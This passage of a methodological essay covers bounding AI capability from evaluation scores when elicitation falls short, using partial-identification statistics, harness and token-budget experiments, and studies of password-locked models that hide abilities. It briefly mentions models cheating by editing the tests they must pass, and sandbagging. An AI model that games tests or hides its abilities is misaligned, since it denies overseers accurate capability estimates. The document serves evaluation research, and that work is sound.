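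None of this helps if a score is too high for reasons other than luck. Suppose evaluator 4's model really solves 50% of the tasks. Its score would be 55% if the grader accepted one in ten wrong answers. The score would also be 55% if the answers to 40 of the 400 tasks were in the model's training data and it solved all of those tasks and half of the rest. Cheating, such as editing the tests that its program is supposed to pass, can also raise a model's score. All three problems can make the measured shortfall negative, and the best score in a pool is the one most likely to be inflated by them.

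An analyst who suspects inflated scores can assume that at most one evaluator's result is affected. The second-highest score is then a valid lower bound, because at least one of the top two is not inflated. Here that bound is 52%, or 46% with the same allowance for sampling error. It applies only to tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions should score about 60% on further questions from that set, but its performance on real attacks could be quite different.

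### Upper bounds from a cap on the shortfall

The infection rate in the HIV survey has an informative upper limit because only 36 results were missing. An elicitation shortfall has no such limit, so the range in the table's second row extends to 100%, an upper limit we knew before anyone tested the model. To lower that limit, the analyst has to *cap* the shortfall, that is, assume it is no larger than a stated amount.

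Capping evaluator 4's shortfall at 1.0 logit puts capability at no more than 1.20, or 77%. If the same cap applies to every evaluator, each one gives a range for capability:

- evaluator 1: 45% to 69%
- evaluator 2: 48% to 72%
- evaluator 3: 52% to 75%
- evaluator 4: 55% to 77%

Capability has to lie in all four ranges, so it is between 55% and 69%. The best score sets the lower end and the worst score sets the upper end. Manski gives a similar example in which data from three clinicians put a survival probability at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all their patients, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result.

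Letting the worst score set the upper limit is risky. Suppose a fifth evaluator with a poor scaffold finds a success rate of 40%. With a cap of 1.0 on every shortfall, the upper limit on capability falls from 69% to 64%, although we have learned only that one more team did badly. With a common cap, we treat this team's failure as evidence about the model, so it is better to give each evaluator a cap that reflects the quality of its set-up. For the original four evaluators, if we allow evaluator 1 a shortfall of up to 2.0 and leave the other three at 1.0, evaluator 2's score sets the upper limit at 72%.

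Scores can show that a cap is too small. With a cap of 0.3 on every shortfall, evaluator 1's result implies a capability of at most 0.10 and evaluator 4's implies at least 0.20, so no capability fits both. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) make the general point that when no value satisfies a combination of assumptions, a decision maker should conclude that some part of the combination is wrong. Here the smallest common cap that leaves any capability possible is 0.40, the distance between the highest and lowest levels. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) calls the corresponding number the *falsification point*, the smallest relaxation of an assumption at which the identified set is no longer empty.

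Sampling error weakens this test considerably. The four levels would differ even if the evaluators had equal shortfalls, and evaluators 1 and 4 are the most distant of six pairs. After allowing for sampling error and the choice of pair, the test rejects only caps below about 0.04 at the 5% level. With ten times as many tasks and the same success rates, it would reject caps below 0.29. No amount of data of this kind can show that a cap is too large, or rule out a cap of 1.0 when every evaluator falls short by 2.0.

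Counting the affected attempts can sometimes bound how much a test's restrictions lowered the score. Suppose evaluator 4 stopped 60 of its 400 attempts at the token limit and scored them all as failures. If the other 340 attempts would have ended as they did, lifting the limit could add at most 60 successes to the 220 recorded, raising the success rate from 55% to 70%. The token limit alone therefore could not explain why a model capable of 80% scored 55%. This bound does not cover other causes of under-elicitation, such as a missing tool.

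Another way to set an upper bound is to consider who will use the model. If the concern is misuse, only the elicitation methods available to attackers matter. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as access to fine-tuning and to versions of the model without safety training. If the best evaluator outperformed every potential attacker, 55% would be an upper bound on what attackers could elicit. They consider this possible in principle but think current evaluations very probably fall short of it. Evaluators also lose their advantage if the model's weights are public or stolen. The argument fails for a misaligned model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

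### The shortfall that would overturn a conclusion

People who disagree about the right cap can often agree on how large the shortfall would have to be to undermine a claim. This *breakdown value* is the claimed limit minus the upper bound with a cap of zero, both in logits. For the claim that the model's capability is below 80% (1.39 logits), it is 1.39 − 0.20 = 1.19 if we cap only evaluator 4's shortfall, and 1.39 − (−0.20) = 1.59 if we apply one cap to all four evaluators.

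| Claim about the model's capability | Breakdown value, evaluator 4 capped | Breakdown value, all evaluators capped |
|---|---|---|
| below 60% | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| below 80% | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| below 95% | 2.74 | 3.15 |

Both columns describe the same situation, measured from different evaluators, so the larger numbers on the right do not make the claims safer. If a model's capability were exactly 80%, for example, evaluators 1 to 4 would have shortfalls of 1.59, 1.47, 1.31 and 1.19. Anyone who reports a breakdown value therefore has to name the evaluator it refers to. Evaluator 4's value is usually more helpful, because people find it easier to judge how much the best available set-up missed than how much the worst one did.

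Sampling error reduces these values. At the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, evaluator 4's true level would be 0.37 instead of 0.20, and a shortfall of 1.02 would be enough to reach the threshold. With one cap for all four evaluators and a Bonferroni correction, the value falls from 1.59 to 1.36.

A breakdown value does not measure how likely such a shortfall is. The Project Naptime scaffold eliminated a shortfall of 3.8 logits in GPT-4 Turbo's results, which is larger than any number in the table, but that was one model on one type of task. The next section covers the experiments that show which caps are credible.

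### Differences between models and growth over time

Comparing two models requires a weaker assumption than a cap on each model's shortfall. If their shortfalls differ by at most δ, the difference between their capabilities is within δ of the difference between their levels. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5's level is 0.14 units above o3's. With δ = 0.1, GPT-5 is more capable by 0.04 to 0.24 units. With δ = 0.2, the range is −0.06 to 0.34 units, so either model could be more capable.

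Any cap on the individual shortfalls also gives a δ. If both lie between 0 and 0.3, they cannot differ by more than 0.3. But δ can be small even when the cap is large. For example, two similar models that took the same tests might both have scored much higher with a better scaffold, but by similar amounts.

The same method bounds growth over time. Ho and colleagues estimate growth of 0.55 units a year. If the shortfall drifts by at most 0.1 units a year in either direction, that estimate becomes a range from 0.45 to 0.65. Widening their confidence interval by 0.1 at each end gives a range from 0.35 to 0.77. For the claim that capability is growing at all, the breakdown value is a drift of 0.55 units a year, or 0.45 if we use the lower end of their original interval.

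The claim that growth accelerated in April 2024 is more fragile, because the drift could have changed direction at the same time. If the drift could be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 in each period, the measured increase of 0.337 in the yearly rate means the true increase was between 0.137 and 0.537. If the drift could be as large as 0.17 in either direction, growth might not have accelerated.

A cap on the shortfall also limits its average drift over long periods. If the shortfall always lies between 0 and 0.3 units, it cannot change by more than 0.3 units, so true average growth over five years can differ from the measured average by at most 0.06 units a year.

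Manski and John Pepper introduced limits of this kind, which they call *bounded variation* assumptions, to study how capital punishment affects murder rates and how handgun laws affect crime. They wanted to know what would have happened in places that adopted a new law if they had kept the old one. Researchers usually answer such questions by assuming that something stayed exactly the same, and different versions of this assumption give different answers.

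Evaluators face a similar question when they have not run a model with a new scaffold. Suppose model V reached a level of 0 with an old scaffold. Model W reached −0.5 with the old scaffold and 0.3 with a new one. There are three simple predictions for V with the new scaffold:

- V stays at its old level of 0, or 50%.
- V reaches the same level as W, 0.3, or 57%.
- V gains as much as W did, 0.8 logits, and reaches 69%.

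These cannot all be correct, and there is little reason to expect any to hold exactly. Suppose instead that V would end up within 0.4 of W's level, and that its gain would be within 0.3 of W's. The first limit puts V between −0.1 and 0.7, and the second puts it between 0.5 and 1.1. Together they leave 0.5 to 0.7, or 62% to 67%. Tightening both limits to 0.1 would give ranges of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.9, which do not overlap, so at least one of the tighter limits must be wrong.

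### More effort and diminishing returns

Evaluators can often rank set-ups by effort even if they cannot say how far each one falls short of the model's full capability. The simplest assumption is that more effort never hurts, so the level a model reaches cannot fall as its token budget rises. Under this assumption, the level reached at one budget gives only a lower bound on the level at larger budgets.

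A related approach is to assume an ordering of the models. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper bounded the effect of education on wages using aptitude test scores. A conventional analysis would assume that people with different scores would earn the same on average if they had the same schooling. As *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* explains, a *monotone instrument* replaces this equality with an inequality, which here means assuming only that people with higher scores would earn at least as much on average.

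For AI models, training compute could take the place of the test score. Suppose a developer has a small, a medium and a large model from the same family, with levels of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 logits. Assume that a larger model in the family is at least as capable as a smaller one. The medium model's capability is then at least 0.5, or 62%, although it showed only 55%, so its evaluators missed at least 0.3 logits. The assumption gives no upper bounds on its own, but if we also cap every shortfall at 1.0 logits, the medium model's capability is at most 1.2. The small model's capability can be no higher, so its upper limit drops from 82% to 77%. Similarly, Manski and Pepper's monotone instrument had little power by itself but gave fairly tight bounds when combined with two other monotonicity assumptions.

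Upper bounds at larger budgets require diminishing returns. Suppose one set-up reaches the following levels:

| Tokens per task | Level (logits) | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.70 | 33% | |
| 100,000 | −0.10 | 48% | 0.60 |
| 1 million | 0.20 | 55% | 0.30 |

If each tenfold increase adds no more than the one before, ten million tokens would add at most another 0.30. The level at that budget would therefore be between 0.20 and 0.50, or 55% to 62%. At 100 million tokens it would be at most 0.80, or 69%. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, applied this idea to schooling and wages. Adding diminishing returns to Manski and Pepper's monotonicity assumptions substantially lowered the upper bounds on the returns to schooling.

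Assuming diminishing returns does not cap performance at an unlimited budget. The gain could stay at 0.30 for every further tenfold increase, in which case the upper bound keeps rising and passes the 80% threshold at about ten billion tokens per task. The same scores also fit a model that never improves beyond 55%. Setting a ceiling requires a further assumption about how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is at most half the previous one, as it was in the table, all future gains add up to at most 0.30 and the ceiling is 62%. If each can be as large as 80% of the previous one, they can add up to 1.20 and the ceiling rises to 80%. The ceiling therefore depends on the ratio between successive gains, which the analyst has observed only once.

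Even the bound for the next budget is less certain than it looks. With 400 tasks at each budget, sampling error raises the upper limit at ten million tokens from 62% to 70%. The bound also assumes that returns diminish with each tenfold increase in tokens. If they diminish only with each additional token, the level at ten million tokens could be as high as 3.2, or 96%. And the curve describes only one set-up, so a new scaffold could produce a higher curve. The assumption of diminishing returns is testable, though. If the second gain had been clearly larger than the first, the assumption would have been false over that range.

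### Combining bounds with sampling error

Several methods account for sampling error in an identified set, and they can lead to different conclusions. To compare them, we use only evaluator 4's result, treat that set-up as if it had been chosen in advance, and assume its shortfall is at most 1.0. The estimated set runs from 0.20 to 1.20, with a standard error of 0.10 at each end.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that contains the whole identified set in 95% of samples from one that contains the true value in 95% of samples. The interval for the set extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from 0.00 to 1.40. The interval for the value extends only 1.645 standard errors beyond each end, from 0.04 to 1.37, because the true capability can be close to one end of the set but not to both. If it is near the upper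 end, an error at the lower end will almost never exclude it, so the full 5% risk of error can be assigned to the upper end. The 80% threshold, at 1.39, is inside the interval for the set but outside the interval for the value.

The interval for the value is the right one for judging whether this model is below the threshold, since the interval for the set is meant to show which capabilities fit the scores and the cap.

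The 1.645 multiplier is too small when the set is narrow, because the true value can then be close to both ends. With a cap of zero, it would give a 90% interval. An analyst who allowed for a tiny shortfall would then report a shorter interval than one who assumed no shortfall. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that depends on the width of the set. With these data, it is 1.96 for a cap of 0, 1.77 for 0.05, 1.68 for 0.1 and 1.645 for 1.0. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result relies on an unstated assumption about how precisely researchers can estimate the set's width. That assumption isn't needed here, because the analyst sets the width by choosing the cap.

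Bayesian analysts can use bounds without putting a prior on C or B. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, start from the posterior of the quantity the data identify, here the level L. Each value of L implies an identified set for capability, from L to L + 1.0, so the posterior of L gives a posterior for the set. The analyst can then calculate the probability that some value in the set is above the threshold, meaning capability *could* be above it, and the probability that every value is, meaning capability *must* be.

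With a flat prior on L, the chance that evaluator 4's result leaves room for a capability of 80% is as follows.

| Cap on evaluator 4's shortfall | 400 tasks | 40,000 tasks, same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | less than 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 56% | 92% |
| 1.4 | 98% | 100% |

The chance that capability must be above 80% is practically zero in every row. These probabilities move towards 0% or 100% as data accumulate, because the data determine the identified set. The 98% in the bottom row is the probability that the scores and the cap do not rule out the model reaching 80%, not the probability that it can reach 80%.

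Kline and Tamer also suggest calculating the probability that the set is empty, as a test of the assumptions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) proves for a broad class of models that this probability reliably detects wrong assumptions as the data grow. With separate flat priors on the four evaluators' levels, the set is empty with probability 97% for a common cap of 0.2, 59% for a cap of 0.4, and about 0.001% for a cap of 1.0. These figures overstate the evidence against small caps, because flat priors treat all the spread between scores as real. With them, a cap of zero would certainly fail even if all the evaluators had elicited the model equally well. A hierarchical prior on the levels would reduce this problem.

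Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, replace the single bias prior with every prior that fits the assumptions. A cap of 1.0, for example, admits the prior that puts B at 0 with certainty, the one that puts it at 1.0, and everything in between. Each prior produces a posterior mean for C, and the analyst reports the range of these means. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) describes how to calculate this range. The analyst finds the lowest and highest values of C in the identified set for each possible L, then averages the lowest values and the highest values separately over the posterior of L. For evaluator 4, this gives 0.20 to 1.20, or 55% to 77%. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, as data accumulate, the range of means converges to the true identified set if that set has no gaps.

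They also propose a robust credible interval, which has a posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the class. Here it runs from 0.00 to 1.40, the same as Imbens and Manski's interval for the set. A single uniform prior between 0 and 1.0 would give a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.24, which is 23% shorter. Both intervals use the same scores, so the extra precision comes from the shape of the prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that, in some studies of the economy, robust methods have shown that much of the apparent information in a standard posterior came from the prior.

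*Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) argues that considering only one prior, or every possible prior, often misrepresents what a researcher knows, and it proposes sets of priors in between. For example, an analyst might believe that small shortfalls are more likely than large ones but be unsure how quickly the probability declines. With the exponential bias priors from the earlier example, whose means range from 0.5 to 1.5, the chance that the model exceeds 80% is between 6% and 40%, which is a wide range but uses only priors the analyst can defend.

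### Acting on a wide range

The oldest objection to bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers. Manski reports that by 1977 Cochran had downplayed it because the resulting errors were too large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly observes that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect are often uninteresting in practice because they include zero, so they do not show whether the treatment helps or harms. A developer could reasonably object that a range of 55% to 100% for a model's capability is also too wide to be useful.

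Manski replies that a wide range correctly describes what the data and the credible assumptions leave open, and that researchers should accept this. Narrowing the range would require another assumption, and the developer should know what it is. This is a good reason to publish bounds, but it does not determine what the developer should do.

The developer needs a decision rule that works with a range. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, and releasing the model without them costs 10 units if it can reach 80% and nothing otherwise. A developer who minimises expected cost should add safeguards if the model's chance of reaching 80% is above 10%. The exponential priors give chances of 6% and 40%, so two developers with the same scores could make opposite decisions.

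The *minimax-regret* rule, which Manski recommends, doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between the loss from an action and the loss from the best action in the same circumstances. If the identified set includes capabilities on both sides of the threshold, adding safeguards leads to a regret of at most 1, if they turn out to be unnecessary, while leaving them out can lead to a regret of 9. The rule is to choose the action with the smallest maximum regret, so the developer adds safeguards.

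A serious weakness of this rule is that, without a cap, it would call for safeguards on every model, however weak, because every model's identified set would extend above the threshold. With a cap, the decision depends on whether the cap is above or below the breakdown value. If the measured levels are exact, the rule calls for safeguards when evaluator 4's shortfall is capped at 1.20 but not when it is capped at 1.18.

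Dominitz and Manski try to soften this sharp line between possible and impossible by giving each possible state of the world a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, and multiplying the regret in that state by it. Unlike probabilities, these degrees do not have to add up to one. If a capability below 80% has a degree of 1, the developer should add safeguards when the degree for a capability above 80% exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. Choosing the degrees still takes judgement, and may be no easier than choosing a bias prior.

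Accounting for sampling error can make the cutoff less sharp without requiring a new kind of input. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies the robust Bayesian approach to decisions, using the result that the worst expected loss over all priors equals the expected value of the worst loss in the identified set. With a cap of 1.0 on evaluator 4's shortfall, there is a 3% chance that the set reaches 80%, so the worst expected loss without safeguards is about 0.3 units, less than the 1-unit loss from using them. With a cap of 1.2, the chance is 56% and the worst expected loss is 5.6 units.

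The decision changes at a cap of about 1.06. The developer therefore only needs to know whether evaluator 4 could have missed more than about one logit, not the shape of the bias prior or the exact size of the shortfall. The answer depends on the set-up, and further elicitation work on the same model can provide evidence about it.

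## Measuring the shortfall with elicitation experiments

The developer in the last example needed to know whether evaluator 4 could have missed more than about one logit of the model's capability. The developer cannot learn this from more scores from similar set-ups. Retesting the same model on the same tasks with much stronger elicitation can reveal a shortfall that large, but cannot rule one out.

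### What a second level of elicitation adds

The levels a model reaches under weak and strong elicitation are

weak level = C − b(weak)

strong level = C − b(strong)

Subtracting the first from the second gives

gain = b(weak) − b(strong)

Both set-ups use the same model, so its capability cancels when we subtract the weak set-up's score from the strong set-up's. The resulting gain is b(weak) − b(strong). Since b(strong) cannot be negative, the shortfall b(weak) is at least as large as the gain, and exceeds it by exactly b(strong), the shortfall that remains under the strong set-up.

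Suppose a new team gives the model from the four-evaluator example better tools and more tokens, and it solves 70% of 400 tasks, or 0.85 logits. This is 0.65 logits above evaluator 4's result, so evaluator 4 missed some of the model's capability. The model's true capability could still be 1.5 logits, which would make the shortfall 1.30 for evaluator 4 and 0.65 for the new team, or it could be higher. The experiment therefore sets a minimum for evaluator 4's shortfall but no maximum. If the new team had gained nothing, that minimum would be zero.

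The experiment also changes which shortfall people have to judge. Before it, the claim that capability is below 80% held unless evaluator 4's elicitation fell short by at least 1.19 logits. Now the claim holds unless the new team's better set-up still fell short by at least 0.54 logits.

All of this requires the same model version, comparable tasks and the same scoring rules in both arms. The estimated gain also has sampling error. If the two teams each drew a separate sample of 400 tasks, the gain of 0.65 would have a standard error of 0.15 and a one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.40. Running both arms on the same tasks usually reduces this error, because differences in task difficulty then affect both.

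*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2025, is a checklist for researchers. They choose an appropriate baseline and a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test data from leaking into the development of prompts and scaffolds. Each step prevents a particular error in the measured gain. For example, a broken baseline or a scaffold tuned on the test tasks makes the gain look too large. AISI's researchers also report attempts that failed to improve performance. This saves colleagues from repeating them, and it matters for anyone who later builds a bias prior from the results, because a record of successes alone would exaggerate the typical gain.

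### Two harnesses for one model

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a model uses its actions compared with how efficiently people do.

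ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between requests and used *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. These headline scores come from different reasoning settings, so the following table compares the harnesses at each setting.

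| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

This experiment comes unusually close to measuring a shortfall. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter scored 98.6%, leaving only 1.4 points to gain, so the Standard harness fell short by between 35.9 and 37.3 points on these games. The shortfall has no such upper limit in logits, because the logit scale is unbounded. For example, 98.6% and 99.9% are 2.7 logits apart, and harder games could reveal further differences.

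Whether the 36 points count as a shortfall depends on the stated class of methods. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface. If the class allows only that interface, it excludes the Provider Adapter's result, and the 36 points are not a shortfall.

Stronger elicitation was also cheaper here. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. So it is unsafe to assume that more effort never hurts in a single set-up, although the assumption still holds for the best method available within each budget.

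OpenAI had run a similar comparison in July on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A developer has an interest in attributing a low score to the harness, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make that explanation more credible.

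Sol gained about 1.4 logits and Astra, at maximum effort, about 3.7. The comparison is rough because the games and harnesses were not identical, and an efficiency score is not quite a success rate. Still, the difference is a reason to doubt that two models from one developer have equal shortfalls in the same harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses is even less reliable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

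### Token budgets

A token budget is easier to vary than a harness, because evaluators can let a model run for a long time and then count the tasks it had solved within each smaller budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) did this for cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

On the cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best current models' estimated time horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to 14. The smaller budget understated the horizon at least sevenfold. AISI had earlier estimated, with the smaller budget, that horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes more than a year. The measured gain could be too large if an agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens works differently from one whose longer run the analyst cuts off at that point.

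AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run was roughly proportional to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. This shortfall lowers some tasks' logits more than others', so evaluators can look for it by checking whether the runs that fail on long tasks also reach the token limit.

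Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI's fitted trend in cybersecurity horizons rose by about 1.6 doublings at 50 million tokens for every doubling at 2.5 million. The shortfall was growing, so the smaller budget understated the horizons' growth rate as well as their length.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run at the 50 million limit cost about $10, although the total rises quickly with many tasks and repeats. On two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced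 gains of up to 59%, with no plateau.

Other work is more mixed on how long such gains continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked and then declined. This supports the previous section's assumption of diminishing returns only beyond the peak, so an analyst who extrapolated from budgets below the peak would set the upper bound too low. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models reached a plateau as their runs grew longer. AISI also found a plateau on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, and suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

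### When a different scaffold makes no difference

METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, usually tests models with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and executes the one that other copies of the model rate highest. Sceptics have suggested that commercial coding tools, which developers optimise for their own models, would do much better.

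METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether models perform better with their developers' commercial tools. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and with ReAct, and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex and with Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed its preliminary result.

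METR concludes that the choice between these scaffolds does not make a huge difference for the two models. This conclusion is reasonable, and it makes one specific cause of a shortfall less likely. But it is weak evidence about b(weak), since both scaffolds could lack the same technique. METR also notes that its versions of the commercial tools were rough and that their makers designed them mainly for work with a human user. GPT-5 sometimes ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user. The supposedly strong arm of an experiment can thus be weaker than the baseline, so evaluators should check it for faults before they interpret a small gain. METR did this and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

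Older results show a similar contrast between large and small gains. METR (2024) found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 raised its success on a set of agent tasks from 5% to 30%, while METR's own work on prompts, tools and selection of actions added only 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published improvements of this kind and estimated that most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. The review included no new experiments, and the models it covered are now old.

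### Models with a known hidden ability

In all of these experiments b(strong) is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two ways to build such a model. A *password-locked* model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly when it does not. A *circuit-broken* model receives additional training that also changes its internal representations when the password is absent, which is meant to make the ability harder to recover.

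The model's score with the password serves as the ceiling. Suppose a locked model solves 80% of its tasks with the password and 20% without it, a gap of 2.77 logits. If an elicitation method that does not use the password raises the score to 65%, it has recovered 2.01 logits, or 72% of the hidden ability, and left a shortfall of 0.77 logits. Researchers can measure this shortfall because they observe the scores both with and without the password. The ceiling applies only to the ability hidden by the password, and a better scaffold might raise the score with the password too.

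*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower domain. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and so needs no demonstrations, often worked too but was less reliable.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the capability of both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques appeared to help. Prompting alone would have left almost no shortfall in the first experiment and a substantial one in the second, so evaluators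 should not assume that a recovery rate measured on multiple-choice questions applies to agentic work.

Models that researchers deliberately locked may also be easier to unlock than models that come to underperform on their own, a caveat that *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives for its positive results with fine-tuning.

### Building a bias prior from earlier experiments

An evaluator who cannot run a strong elicitation experiment on a new model can still use the gains measured on earlier models. Medical statisticians face the same task when they pool clinical trials, some of which have flaws that tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. In trials with inadequate *allocation concealment*, for example, the staff who enrol patients can find out which treatment the next patient will receive.

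A single *meta-analysis*, which pools the trials of one treatment, usually has too few trials to estimate the effect of the flaw. *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) therefore estimates the effect from earlier meta-analyses that each include both sound and flawed trials, and uses the result as a prior for the bias in a new meta-analysis. *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses* (Sterne) gives estimates, as log odds ratios, from 250 trials in 33 meta-analyses. Each estimate has a counterpart in the elicitation model.

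| Part of the bias model | Estimate | Counterpart for elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | −0.47 | average shortfall of ordinary set-ups |
| Uncertainty about that average (variance) | 0.009 | uncertainty from having tested few models |
| Variation between meta-analyses (variance) | 0.06 | variation in B from model to model |
| Variation between trials in one meta-analysis (variance) | 0.25 | variation in uₑ between evaluators |

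To correct a flawed trial, the analyst subtracts the average bias from its result and adds all three variances to its sampling variance. Even an infinitely large flawed trial then has a variance of 0.32 (a standard deviation of 0.56). Averaging an unlimited number of flawed trials removes 0.25 of that variance but leaves 0.069 (a standard deviation of 0.26). Welton and colleagues conclude that flawed trials are likely to add little precision "however numerous or large their size". In a meta-analysis of the drug clozapine, the correction reduced the weight of the flawed trials from 81% to 37%.

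The same method works for elicitation, except that even strong elicitation can fall short, whereas Welton and colleagues assume that sound trials have no bias. Past gains therefore provide a prior only for b(weak) − b(strong), and the analyst has to judge b(strong) separately.

Suppose evaluators have tested five earlier models with both a set-up like evaluator 4's and a strong one, and found that the strong one gave gains of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 logits. For simplicity, we ignore sampling error in these gains. Their mean is 0.70 and their standard deviation 0.35. For a sixth model, the standard deviation of the prediction is slightly larger, at 0.39, because five models determine the mean only roughly. Evaluator 4 found a level of 0.20, so the strong set-up should reach about 0.90, or 71%. Under a normal distribution and a flat prior on C, the strong set-up has an 11% chance of reaching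 80%. A Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails suit such a small sample, gives about 15%.

These probabilities apply to the strong set-up, not to the model's capability. If the analyst believes that the strong set-up falls short of that capability by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.3, the 11% becomes 33%. Most of the 33% therefore depends on a quantity that none of the five experiments measured.

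Past gains can also support a cap on the new model's gain. If the new model is like another random draw from the same population as the five earlier models, it has a one in six chance of a gain above their largest, 1.2 logits. To reduce that chance to 5%, evaluators would need 19 earlier models. The cap again excludes whatever the strong set-up missed, so evaluators must add an allowance for that.

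When there are too few experiments, expert opinion can fill the gap. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) asked assessors to compare each study with an ideal version of itself, and that ideal version with the question the decision-maker cares about. For each source of bias, the assessors marked a range they thought twice as likely as not to contain the true value. If the biases are independent, their means and variances can be added. For eight studies of a treatment given in pregnancy, the adjustment changed the odds ratio only from 0.28 to 0.25 but almost tripled the variance of the pooled estimate on the log scale.

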